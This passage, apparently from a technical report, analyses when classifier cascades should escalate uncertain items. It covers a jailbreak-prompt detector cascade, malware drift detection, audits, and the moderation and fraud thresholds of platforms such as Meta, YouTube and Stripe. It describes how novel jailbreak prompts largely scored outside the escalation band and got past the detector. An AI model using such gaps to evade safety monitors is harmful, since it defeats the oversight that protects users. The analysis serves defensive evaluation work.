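Mamba's score of 0.981 is limited evidence that the last stage could have caught these attacks, because the test has two weaknesses. First, 97% of the test prompts are malicious, so a system that flags everything scores higher, at 0.985. Mamba did distinguish attacks from harmless prompts to some extent, but it flagged 42 of the 100 harmless prompts, while the full cascade flagged seven. Second, all 100 harmless prompts came from a single source, so neither count reliably estimates false alarms in ordinary traffic.

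Second, Mamba's training data very probably included the five held-out sources. Its developers trained it on the jailbreak collection and on altered versions of the prompts, then used the same trained model in all three tests. The paper doesn't state outright that the held-out sources were included, but nothing in its description of Mamba's training excludes them. The mixed training set contains a random 70% of the prompts from all nine sources. If Mamba was trained on that set, its training data included about 70% of the test prompts.

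Results for other classifiers show how much this could matter. The table gives their F1 on the held-out sources after each kind of training.

| Classifier | Trained on the four other sources | Trained on a mix of all nine |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.412 | 0.991 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.645 | 0.969 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.795 | 0.997 |

LightGBM's 0.991 comes from a separate experiment that appears to have used the mixed training set. With that training, even a word-counting classifier does better than Mamba on these attacks. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether Mamba recognizes new attacks better than LightGBM does.

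Gemma is a better guide to what a stronger classifier could add. When trained on only the four other sources, it caught 66.5% of the held-out attacks, while LightGBM caught 26%. WildGuard, which the researchers used as released, caught 82.7% but also flagged roughly 40 of the 100 harmless prompts. These results suggest that a language model could catch many of the attacks LightGBM missed, if they were escalated to it.

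### The effect of the band on familiar prompts

On familiar prompts, the cascade did worse than LightGBM alone, with an F1 of 0.911 compared with 0.968. F1 had already fallen to 0.909 when the researchers put the pattern filter in front of LightGBM, before they added Mamba, so the band did not cause the drop. LightGBM alone made 199 errors, and an F1 of 0.909 implies about 600. The most likely explanation is that the filter, which decided 18% of the prompts, blocked several hundred harmless ones that later stages had no chance to correct.

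Escalation had little effect on familiar prompts because only 1.9% of them reached Mamba. F1 rose by 0.002, which amounts to about 15 fewer errors. An operator who tested the cascade only on familiar prompts might reasonably conclude that the last stage was hardly worth running.

The cascade was cheaper than Mamba but slower. The researchers estimate that LightGBM costs $2.77 per million prompts and Mamba $6.80. Their estimate of $3.58 for the cascade on the held-out sources omits the cost of running LightGBM on the escalated prompts. Including it gives about $4.15. The cascade took 42.8 milliseconds per prompt on average, compared with 24.3 for Mamba alone, because LightGBM is slower than Mamba on a graphics processor.

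### Widening the band

Another experiment tested wider bands on altered text. LightGBM did much worse here than in the main test, apparently because it had been trained only on unaltered prompts. The share of attacks caught is calculated from the published F1 and precision.

| Margin | Escalation band | Prompts escalated | F1 | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45–0.55 | 3.6% | 0.346 | 21% |
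| 0.15 | 0.35–0.65 | 11.3% | 0.429 | 28% |
| 0.25 | 0.25–0.75 | 20.0% | 0.514 | 35% |
| 0.35 | 0.15–0.85 | 34.4% | 0.645 | 49% |

Even when the cascade escalated a third of all prompts, it missed half of the attacks. Mamba alone caught 94% of attacks in altered text, so its errors can account for at most six percentage points of those misses. At least 45% of the attacks must have scored below 0.15. To catch them, the operator would have to lower the edge of the band into the range where most harmless prompts score.

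Majhi and colleagues trained a router to decide when to escalate, using LightGBM's score and five simple features of the text, such as its length. On familiar prompts, it raised F1 from 0.970 to 0.980 while escalating only 1.1% of them. On altered text, it escalated just 0.4%, and F1 fell to 0.314, below both LightGBM alone (0.346) and a fixed margin of 0.10 (0.387). The router had learned from familiar prompts when to accept LightGBM's classifications, and it kept accepting them after the text changed.

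The same margin can also have very different effects at different thresholds. On a toxicity task, LightGBM's best threshold was 0.15, and a margin of 0.15 escalated 99.5% of comments. The researchers explain that a band from 0 to 0.30 covers nearly all scores. That band is centred on the tuned threshold, but their stated rule centres it on 0.5, so it is unclear which version each experiment used. For familiar jailbreak prompts, the tuned threshold was 0.33, just outside a band centred on 0.5.

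### Malware that changes over time

Malware detection has a longer record of distribution shift, because malware authors keep changing their programs and researchers can test a detector on programs from later years. Security researchers call this shift concept drift. Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017), in *Transcend*, proposed rejecting programs that looked too different from the training data and passing them to an analyst. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, revised the method and called their version Transcendent.

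Both use conformal p-values, which compare a new item with labeled examples of the class that the classifier has predicted for it. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a dissimilarity score, which is higher for items that fit a class less well.
2. Calculate this score for labeled calibration items.
3. Calculate it for the new item, using its predicted class.
4. Find the share of calibration items in that class that are at least as dissimilar as the new item.

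This share is the new item's credibility. If it is below the rejection threshold for the predicted class, the system rejects the prediction.

Barbero and colleagues illustrate the method for a linear SVM with a dissimilarity score that is higher for items closer to the decision boundary. Suppose a detector classifies an app as harmless at a distance of 0.4 from the boundary. If 30 of 1,000 harmless calibration apps are at least as close, the new app's credibility is 0.03. If the rejection threshold for harmless predictions is 0.05, the system sends the app to an analyst because its credibility is below the threshold.

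Now suppose the detector classifies another app as malicious, also at a distance of 0.4 from the boundary, and 40 of 200 malicious calibration apps are at least as close. The prediction's credibility is 0.20. This is above the rejection threshold of 0.10 for malicious predictions, so the system accepts the prediction, although the first app needs review at the same distance.

With this dissimilarity score, credibility restates an app's distance from the boundary. The two rejection thresholds mark the edges of an escalation band, which can extend further on one side of the boundary than the other. A misclassified app far from the boundary has high credibility, so the method accepts the prediction. Credibility can measure unfamiliarity only if the dissimilarity score does, for example by using an app's distance from the centre of its predicted class.

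### Four years of Android malware

Barbero and colleagues tested the method on 232,848 harmless and 26,387 malicious Android apps from 2014 to 2018. They trained a linear SVM on the 2014 apps and tested it month by month on the later ones. Without rejection, the detector became worse than random in less than a year. They chose a separate rejection threshold for each class to maximise F1 on the predictions they kept, while rejecting less than 15% of the calibration apps.

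They compared credibility with the detector's output probability under three ways of using the training data. The first held out one set of apps for calibration. The second divided the training data into ten parts and held out each in turn. The third trained ten detectors, each with its own calibration set, and accepted a prediction only if a majority of them did. The table gives F1 summarised over the 48 test months.

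| Calibration | No rejection | Kept, using credibility | Kept, using probability | Rejected, using credibility | Rejected, using probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One held-out set | 0.440 | 0.762 | 0.388 | 0.000 | 0.426 |
| Ten parts | 0.480 | 0.829 | 0.531 | 0.000 | 0.410 |
| Vote of ten detectors | 0.483 | 0.950 | 0.532 | 0.064 | 0.410 |

The "no rejection" column comes from the credibility runs. Without rejection, the probability runs scored slightly lower, at 0.405 to 0.456. Rejecting by probability helped little, and with one held-out set it made the kept predictions slightly worse. Rejecting by credibility helped a lot, and the first two methods kept F1 above 0.8 for two years.

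F1 ignores harmless apps that a detector correctly allows, so a zero in the table means only that the rejected group contained no malware the detector had caught. The researchers interpreted the zeros more broadly, to mean that the detector would have misclassified every rejected app. But the system rejected an average of 26 apps a day, or about 38,600 over four years, and the whole dataset contains only 26,387 malicious apps, so at least 12,000 of the rejected apps were harmless. The detector had probably classified most of these correctly, and an analyst would still have had to check them.

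### Why credibility did better than probability

A similar test on Windows programs casts doubt on whether credibility contains information that distance from the threshold lacks. In that test, the researchers calculated dissimilarity from the classifier's own output probability, so credibility and probability ranked the programs on each side of the threshold in the same order, apart from ties. Credibility still did better, especially when the malware changed sharply in one month.

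The advantage in that test must therefore have come mainly from where each method placed its rejection thresholds. The same is probably true of the Android test if its detector used the boundary distance described for linear SVMs. In the Android test, rejecting by probability removed many malicious apps that the detector had correctly flagged, while rejecting by credibility removed malicious apps that it had missed.

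If credibility did measure distance from the boundary in the Android test, many of the missed apps must have been only slightly on the harmless side. This is plausible when malware changes gradually, since an app that still shares features with older malware may only just cross the boundary. GuardChain's held-out attacks came from different sources, and most scored outside the band. Distance from the threshold can therefore remain useful while inputs change slowly but fail when a new kind of attack appears.

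The Android system rejected roughly 20% of apps, but that was only 26 a day. This percentage is based on the researchers' equating a 15% rejection rate with about 20 apps a day. They cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day, more than enough to cover the rejected apps. On a platform that screens a million items a day, the same share would mean 200,000 reviews.

The results also depended on how much the inputs changed. Jordaney and colleagues had simulated drift by joining two malware collections. By a standard measure of difference between distributions, their training and test malware differed by 697, compared with an average of 190 in the later Android data. Barbero and colleagues concluded that this larger difference had made changed samples easier to detect. PDF files collected over five weeks changed little, and thresholds on output probability worked much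 better on them, although credibility still did best.

### Signals that don't depend on the threshold

Distance from the training data addresses the problem more directly, because it measures how similar an input is to those the classifier has seen. Hein and colleagues showed that radial basis function networks, which score an input by how close it is to stored points, give all classes nearly equal probabilities when the input is far from those points. With two classes, an unfamiliar post would score about 0.5. The forum's cost-based band, from 0.05 to 0.80, would include that score, but its original band, from 0.10 to 0.30, would not.

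Training can also make an ordinary network less confident about strange inputs. Hein and colleagues trained image classifiers to give equal probabilities to all classes on images of random noise, including noise adjusted to make the network as confident as possible. This reduced confidence on noise and on unrelated kinds of images, with little loss of accuracy on the original task. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class, whose probability comes to dominate as an input moves away from the training data. A screening system could escalate items that score highly for this class.

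For a classifier that counts words, a simple measure of how unfamiliar a post is would be its share of unknown words. Majhi and colleagues suggest widening the band based on a measure of this kind. It would flag the new scam with a score of 0.12, but it would also flag harmless posts about a new product or in a language the classifier rarely processes, and it would miss harmful posts made of familiar words. If 2% of a million daily posts are unfamiliar, escalating them all adds 20,000 reviews a day.

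Disagreement among models cannot reveal an error that all of them make. On GuardChain's held-out sources, LightGBM caught 26% of attacks and the best SVM caught 27%, so at least 47% passed both, and disagreement between the two could not have revealed them. Both classifiers count words and were trained on the same four sources. On familiar prompts, only 23% of errors were common to an SVM and Mamba, so different types of model may be more useful together. But running a language model on every prompt gives up most of the savings of a cascade.

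Voting among ten detectors gave the best results on Android malware, although all ten were linear SVMs. An operator can also change the number of votes required without retraining. A stricter rule might suit network intrusion detection, where a missed attack can be very damaging, but requiring all ten detectors to agree eventually led the system to reject every app. In every test period, DroidEvolver, an earlier system with five detectors, rejected more correct predictions than it kept. It also retrained on its own predicted labels, so its mistakes eventually made the detectors worse.

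Some malware defences use a separate drift detector, a model trained to recognise samples that differ from the training data. The defence can then reject those samples or select them for retraining. This separates detecting unfamiliar programs from detecting malicious ones, but the classifier can still mislabel a program that the drift detector does not flag. An adversary may also cause confident errors on purpose, so a signal that works on naturally changing data may fail under attack.

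Barbero and colleagues recommend treating a rising rejection rate as a sign that the detector needs retraining. But traffic can change without the rate rising. On altered text, GuardChain's learned router escalated fewer prompts than before, even though LightGBM was making many more errors.

### Random audits of items nobody escalated

An operator can estimate how many confident errors remain by checking a random sample of the items that the system decided alone. If n random items contain no errors, the Clopper–Pearson bound u on the error rate among all such items takes a simple form. At 95% confidence, it is:

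u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an audit of 3,000 items finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 0.1%. At one minute per item, the audit takes 50 hours. The platform that escalates 2% of its million daily items already spends about 333 hours a day on review, so an audit of this size is feasible. Lowering the bound to 0.01% would take about 30,000 items and 500 hours.

The same platform decides 980,000 items a day without review. If an audit finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.1%, which still allows up to about 980 errors a day. If the audit finds three errors, the bound rises to about 0.26%, or roughly 2,500 errors a day.

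The bound is also a poor guide to the share of harmful items that the system misses. Suppose one in 2,000 automatically decided items is harmful and the classifier allows all the harmful ones. An audit of 3,000 items would still find no errors 22% of the time. If the auditor overlooks one in ten harmful items, the bound after a clean audit rises from 0.10% to 0.11%.

Blocked and allowed items need separate samples. If 2% of automatically decided items are blocks, a random sample of 3,000 contains only about 60 of them. Even if none of those 60 is a mistake, the error rate for blocks could still be as high as 4.9%. Similarly, if unfamiliar items make up 5% of automatic decisions, the sample contains about 150 of them, and their error rate could be as high as 2% even if none is a mistake. An operator who suspects that confident errors are concentrated among unfamiliar items can draw a larger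 random sample from that group, then weight the results by its share of the traffic.

The sample must be random within each group, because an audit of the items nearest the edges of the band would mostly miss attacks like those that GuardChain scored below 0.15. User reports help find individual errors, but they can't replace the sample, because users report some kinds of harmful content more often than others.

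Audits also need to continue after the first clean result. An operator could check 100 random items a day, which takes less than two hours. If a new attack raises the error rate among automatically decided items to 1%, the chance of seeing at least one error is 63% on the first day and 95% within three days. If the rate rises to only 0.1%, it takes about 30 days to reach a 95% chance.

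## What deployed moderation and security systems show

Companies that run large screening systems publish much more about their procedures than about their results. They rarely publish their score distributions, the limits of their escalation bands, or how the error rate changes with distance from the threshold. Anthropic's figure for the share of traffic its probe escalated, about 5.5%, is unusually specific. Companies' documents can therefore show how they use scores to route cases, but not whether most errors occur near the threshold.

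### Automatic removal at Meta

Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system that then decides whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a human reviewer. A new model may have low confidence at first, so reviewers make the final decision and the model learns from it.

Meta reported in *How technology detects violations*, last updated in October 2023, that most removals were automatic and that it sent other potential violations to review teams. It also reported that, for most types of violation, its technology found more than 90% of the content it acted on before any user reported it. That figure excludes violations that nobody found. For example, if a platform has 1,000 harmful posts, of which its classifier finds 500 and users report another 50, the classifier's share is 91% even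 though it missed half of the harmful posts.

Meta puts the potentially most harmful content first in its review queue, rather than sorting by distance from a threshold, because reviewers used to spend too much time on minor or clearly harmless posts. In the forum, suppose two posts score 0.18, but missing the first would cause a loss of 20 and missing the second a loss of 200. With a single threshold of 0.20, the forum would allow both. Reviewing them instead would reduce the expected loss by 2.6 for the first and 35 for the second, although both are 0.02 below the threshold.

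In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would require "much higher confidence before taking down content". Its filters would focus on illegal and severe violations, and Meta would act on less severe ones only after someone reported the post. He acknowledged that Meta would catch "less bad stuff" as a result.

Suppose a platform with calibrated scores raises its removal threshold from 0.90 to 0.98. The chance that a removal right at the threshold is a mistake falls from one in ten to one in fifty. But at least 90% of the posts between the two thresholds break the rules, and these now stay up unless a reviewer sees them. To raise the threshold without missing more violations, the platform would have to extend its escalation band up to 0.98.

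Meta is testing more advanced AI systems for enforcement. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, updated in March 2026, a system will take the lead only after it has consistently beaten existing methods in tests. People will still make the most complex and consequential decisions, such as those on final appeals against disabled accounts. Meta therefore escalates decisions partly based on their consequences, which a risk score doesn't measure.

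Meta reports that one of these systems found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with a mistake rate over 60% lower, and that another stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Meta gives no sample sizes and doesn't explain how it counted mistakes. Even if the new systems do beat the old process, these results don't show that the systems' low-confidence decisions are the most likely to be wrong.

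### YouTube with fewer reviewers

YouTube sharply changed its use of automatic removal in 2020, when the pandemic kept many reviewers at home. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that machine learning normally flags videos and human reviewers assess them. The reviewers clear millions of flagged videos each quarter.

With fewer reviewers, YouTube let its systems remove more videos on their own, rather than removing only what reviewers had time to check. It accepted lower accuracy as a result, particularly for violent extremism and child safety. In the forum, a similar shortage of moderators would leave every post in the escalation band to an automatic decision.

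The table compares the first full quarter under the new arrangement with the quarter before. Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* gives the removals, and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives the appeals and the later count of reinstatements. These counts fit the percentages YouTube published.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
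|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstatements as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstatements as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Video owners appealed almost the same share of removals in both quarters, but their appeals were twice as likely to succeed in the second. If YouTube reinstated 0.7% of the first 6.1 million videos removed in the second quarter, as in the first quarter, it reinstated about 120,000 of the other 5.3 million, or 2.3%. That would fit the expectation that a lower threshold adds less reliable decisions. But human review had also become scarcer for videos that YouTube would have flagged anyway, and the figures don't separate the two effects.

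YouTube also stopped issuing strikes, its formal penalties against a channel, for videos removed without human review unless it had "very high confidence" in a violation. The system therefore had a higher threshold for a strike than for removal. When its confidence fell between the two thresholds, YouTube removed the video without a strike instead of sending it to a human reviewer. YouTube did not publish either threshold.

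### Why reinstatements don't measure misses

If the reinstatements were correct, YouTube wrongly removed at least 161,000 videos in the second quarter. The true number could be much higher, because few owners appealed, and those who received no strike had less reason to. But owners with a good case are more likely to appeal, so the error rate across all removals was probably far below the 50% found among appealed ones, which would put the total at 5.7 million.

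Reinstatements provide no information about the harmful videos a classifier misses, because owners can appeal only removals. Suppose two classifiers each remove 10,000 videos, and owners get 100 of them reinstated in each case. The reinstatement figures are identical even if one classifier misses 500 harmful videos and the other misses 50,000. A platform could also reduce reinstatements by removing only the most obvious violations. To estimate misses, it has to audit a random sample of the videos left up.

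The published counts also change. YouTube limited its appeals total in June 2020 to appeals against video removals, leaving out those against other actions such as age restrictions, according to its log of changes to enforcement data. It later found a bug and cut its count of reinstatements for July to September 2023 by 15%, from 31,183 to 26,483.

### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, requires companies to report on their moderation. The European Commission says these reports should include the accuracy and error rate of automated systems. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced common machine-readable templates and requires the largest platforms to report every six months. Their first reports in this format cover July to December 2025.

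Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the new reports from eight large social media platforms and compared them with 630 million records in a public database where platforms must explain individual moderation actions. All eight platforms had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness. X took a median of 30.9 days to submit a record after making a decision, and TikTok took 17.6. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people.

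Trujillo and colleagues cite earlier work that found the inconsistency most relevant to error rates. X, Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of fully automated moderation, but their database records described the corresponding actions as not fully automated. The error rate for automated decisions depends on which decisions a company counts as automated. Suppose a platform makes 800,000 removals with no human involvement, 2% of them wrong, and 200,000 in which a moderator confirms a doubtful flag, 10% of them wrong. Its error rate for automated decisions is 2% if it counts only the first group and 3.6% if it counts both.

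Even an accurate average would not show whether distance from the threshold identifies errors. A platform that makes one million automatic removals, 30,000 of them wrong, would report 97% accuracy regardless of where the errors fall. If the 50,000 removals nearest the threshold contain 20,000 of the errors, reviewers who check that group would find two thirds of all errors. If the error rate is the same at every score, they would find only 1,500 errors in that group.

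The database's records contain only metadata about each action, with no direct link to the post or video, so outside researchers can't relabel the content and compare their labels with the scores.

### A payment-fraud score with a review range

Companies publish more about the thresholds in their fraud systems. Stripe, a payment processor, gives each payment a risk score from 0 to 99. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, it blocks payments by default if they score 75 or more. It treats payments that score from 65 to 74 as elevated risk and allows them, but merchants on some plans can put them in a manual review queue.

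This escalation band lies entirely below the blocking threshold. A payment scoring 74 can go to review, but Stripe blocks one scoring 75 without review. The cost formulas would extend the band to both sides of the threshold, but they assume that a reviewer can still choose either action. In Stripe's example, the card network has already approved the payment under review, and the merchant can still refund it. A blocked payment never reaches the network, and adding the customer to an allow list helps only with future attempts. Review can therefore undo a wrong approval more easily than a wrong block, which may explain why the band covers only one side.

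Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* describes the score as the probability that a payment leads to a fraudulent dispute or an early fraud warning from the card issuer. If a score of 70 meant a 70% chance of fraud, Stripe would by default accept payments that were usually fraudulent. A 75% threshold would make sense only if blocking a legitimate payment cost three times as much as missing a fraudulent one. Stripe gives no calibration figures on either page, so merchants need to compare the scores with their own disputes before using them as probabilities.

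Misses are easier to count in payments than in moderation, because cardholders often dispute charges they didn't make. The count is still incomplete, since some card issuers resolve fraud internally without reporting it. Wrongly blocked payments are harder to count, because a blocked payment has no outcome to show whether it was genuine. Stripe changes the reported score of a small share of payments to measure its false-positive rate and recall. Stripe doesn't describe the changes, but lowering some high scores would let through payments it normally blocks and show how many were legitimate.

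The threshold can also change. When Stripe detects an attack on a merchant that uses its dynamic thresholds, it temporarily blocks more elevated-risk and high-risk payments. Stripe might therefore allow a payment scoring 70 on Monday and block one with the same score during an attack on Tuesday. A merchant who measured the score's distance from the usual threshold of 75 on both days would be using the wrong threshold on Tuesday.

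### Asking for more evidence

A payment or sign-in system can also respond to a middling score by asking the customer for proof of identity. Stripe, for example, can run 3D Secure, a check by the customer's bank, on medium-risk payments. The customer usually doesn't have to do anything, but the bank may ask for confirmation if something looks unusual. A successful check also typically makes the card issuer liable for fraud disputes, so the merchant loses less if a fraudulent payment gets through.

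Microsoft takes a similar approach to sign-ins. Its *Risk-based access policies* defines sign-in risk as the probability that a sign-in request is unauthorised. An administrator chooses whether to act at low, medium or high risk. *Configure and enable risk policies* recommends requiring multifactor authentication, such as a password plus approval on a phone, at medium or high risk. Acting only at high risk would interrupt fewer users but could let in more attackers.

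This differs from human review because it produces new evidence. Suppose a sign-in has a 30% chance of being unauthorised, and that 95% of genuine users and 2% of attackers pass the check. The odds that someone who passes is an attacker are:

(0.30 / 0.70) × (0.02 / 0.95) ≈ 0.009

The probability is about 0.9% for someone who passes the check and about 89% for someone who fails, so either result makes a doubtful case fairly clear. A reviewer who sees only what the classifier saw can't separate the cases this way. But a phone prompt can't settle whether a post is hateful.

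The value of the check depends on how rarely attackers pass it. With the same pass rates, a sign-in with a 90% chance of being unauthorised before the check still has a 16% chance after passing it. If only 0.1% of attackers pass, that chance falls below 1%. Microsoft treats the sign-in as safe after a successful check, with no action by an administrator, so an attacker who has also taken over the user's phone could clear the warning.

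Microsoft's recommended policy and some common bot checks treat all scores on one side of a threshold the same, regardless of their distance from it. Microsoft's policy covers every sign-in at medium risk or above. Google Cloud documents a reCAPTCHA setting that presents a challenge whenever a user's score is below a chosen threshold.

### What moderation services mean by a score

Moderation services return similar-looking scores that measure different things. AWS's *Score definitions* describes its content-filter score as severity, meaning how strongly the content matches a category such as hate or violence, and states that the score does not measure the model's certainty. For personal data, AWS returns a separate score for the model's confidence that the data is present.

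A model can therefore be certain that an insult is mild and give it a severity of 0.4. If the threshold is 0.6, the distance of 0.2 reflects how mild the insult is, not how likely the model is to be wrong. Escalating such posts may still help, because moderators can disagree about where mild ends. But AWS uses only six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Escalating items within 0.1 of the threshold selects only those scored 0.6, while widening the range to 0.2 adds every item at 0.4 and 0.8. An operator can't use the score alone to get a queue size between these two.

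OpenAI's *Moderation* guide describes the model's scores as its confidence that content belongs in a category. The guide suggests using them for routing and human-review queues, and advises against treating them as automatic blocking decisions. Kivlichan's 2024 release announcement, *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, says the model's scores represent the probability of a violation more accurately than before.

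OpenAI's published test results can't confirm that claim. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the area under the precision–recall curve for each category, which measures how well the scores rank harmful items above harmless ones, not how well calibrated the scores are. The figures run from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. OpenAI also doesn't give the thresholds behind its built-in flags. In one example from the guide, a frame from a war film is flagged for violence with a score of 0.86 but not for graphic violence with a score of 0.38. A developer can't tell how close either score was to changing the result.

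In *How to select thresholds*, Unitary tells customers that its scores are uncalibrated and that they should use their own data to choose a separate threshold for each class of content. Moderation API, another vendor, suggests waiting until moderators have resolved a few hundred items, then finding the review zone by comparing the scores of allowed and rejected items. This method uses only items from the review queue, so it can miss errors the model made with high confidence.

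Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, has published thresholds with measured results. Its *More better model information and threshold optimizations* gives an example for a model that scores how likely English Wikipedia edits are to be damaging. Reviewing every edit that scores above 0.148 should catch 91% of the damaging ones. The listed filter rate of 0.743 means reviewers could skip about 74% of edits. This is one-sided escalation, since only edits above the threshold go to review. With these figures, an editor can see how much checking the threshold requires and how many damaging edits it misses.

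### When the provider updates the model

A threshold chosen for one model may not suit the next. OpenAI warns developers that custom policies based on its moderation scores may need recalibration as it continues to upgrade the service. In 2024 it promised more consistent scores across future models, but developers would still need to check their own traffic.

Suppose the forum buys its scores from a provider whose new model adds 1 to every post's logit. The ranking stays the same, but the forum's fixed threshold and band now select different posts.

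| Forum setting | Fixed score | Equivalent score on the old model |
|---|---|---|
| Lower edge of the band | 0.05 | 0.019 |
| Decision threshold | 0.20 | 0.084 |
| Upper edge of the band | 0.80 | 0.595 |

The lower edge has moved into a range where harmless posts are common, so moderators could face a much longer queue. The forum now automatically blocks posts that scored between about 0.60 and 0.80 on the old model, instead of sending them for review. A real update can also change the ranking of posts, and then no single adjustment to the threshold restores the old decisions.

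Merchants who use Stripe can face a similar change. Stripe is retiring its default rule for blocking high risk scores and replacing it with settings that use separate models, though merchants can still write rules based on the old score. The newer scores also run from 0 to 99, but one predicts fraudulent disputes and another early fraud warnings, so a cut-off of 75 may not block the same payments on each.

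In the Wikimedia example, the system generates the threshold statistics when it trains the model, so a new model comes with new thresholds for the same recall. Customers of other services can do something similar by running the old and new models on the same labeled sample before switching. They also need to compare the errors outside the band, because the new model may escalate the same number of posts but a different set of them.
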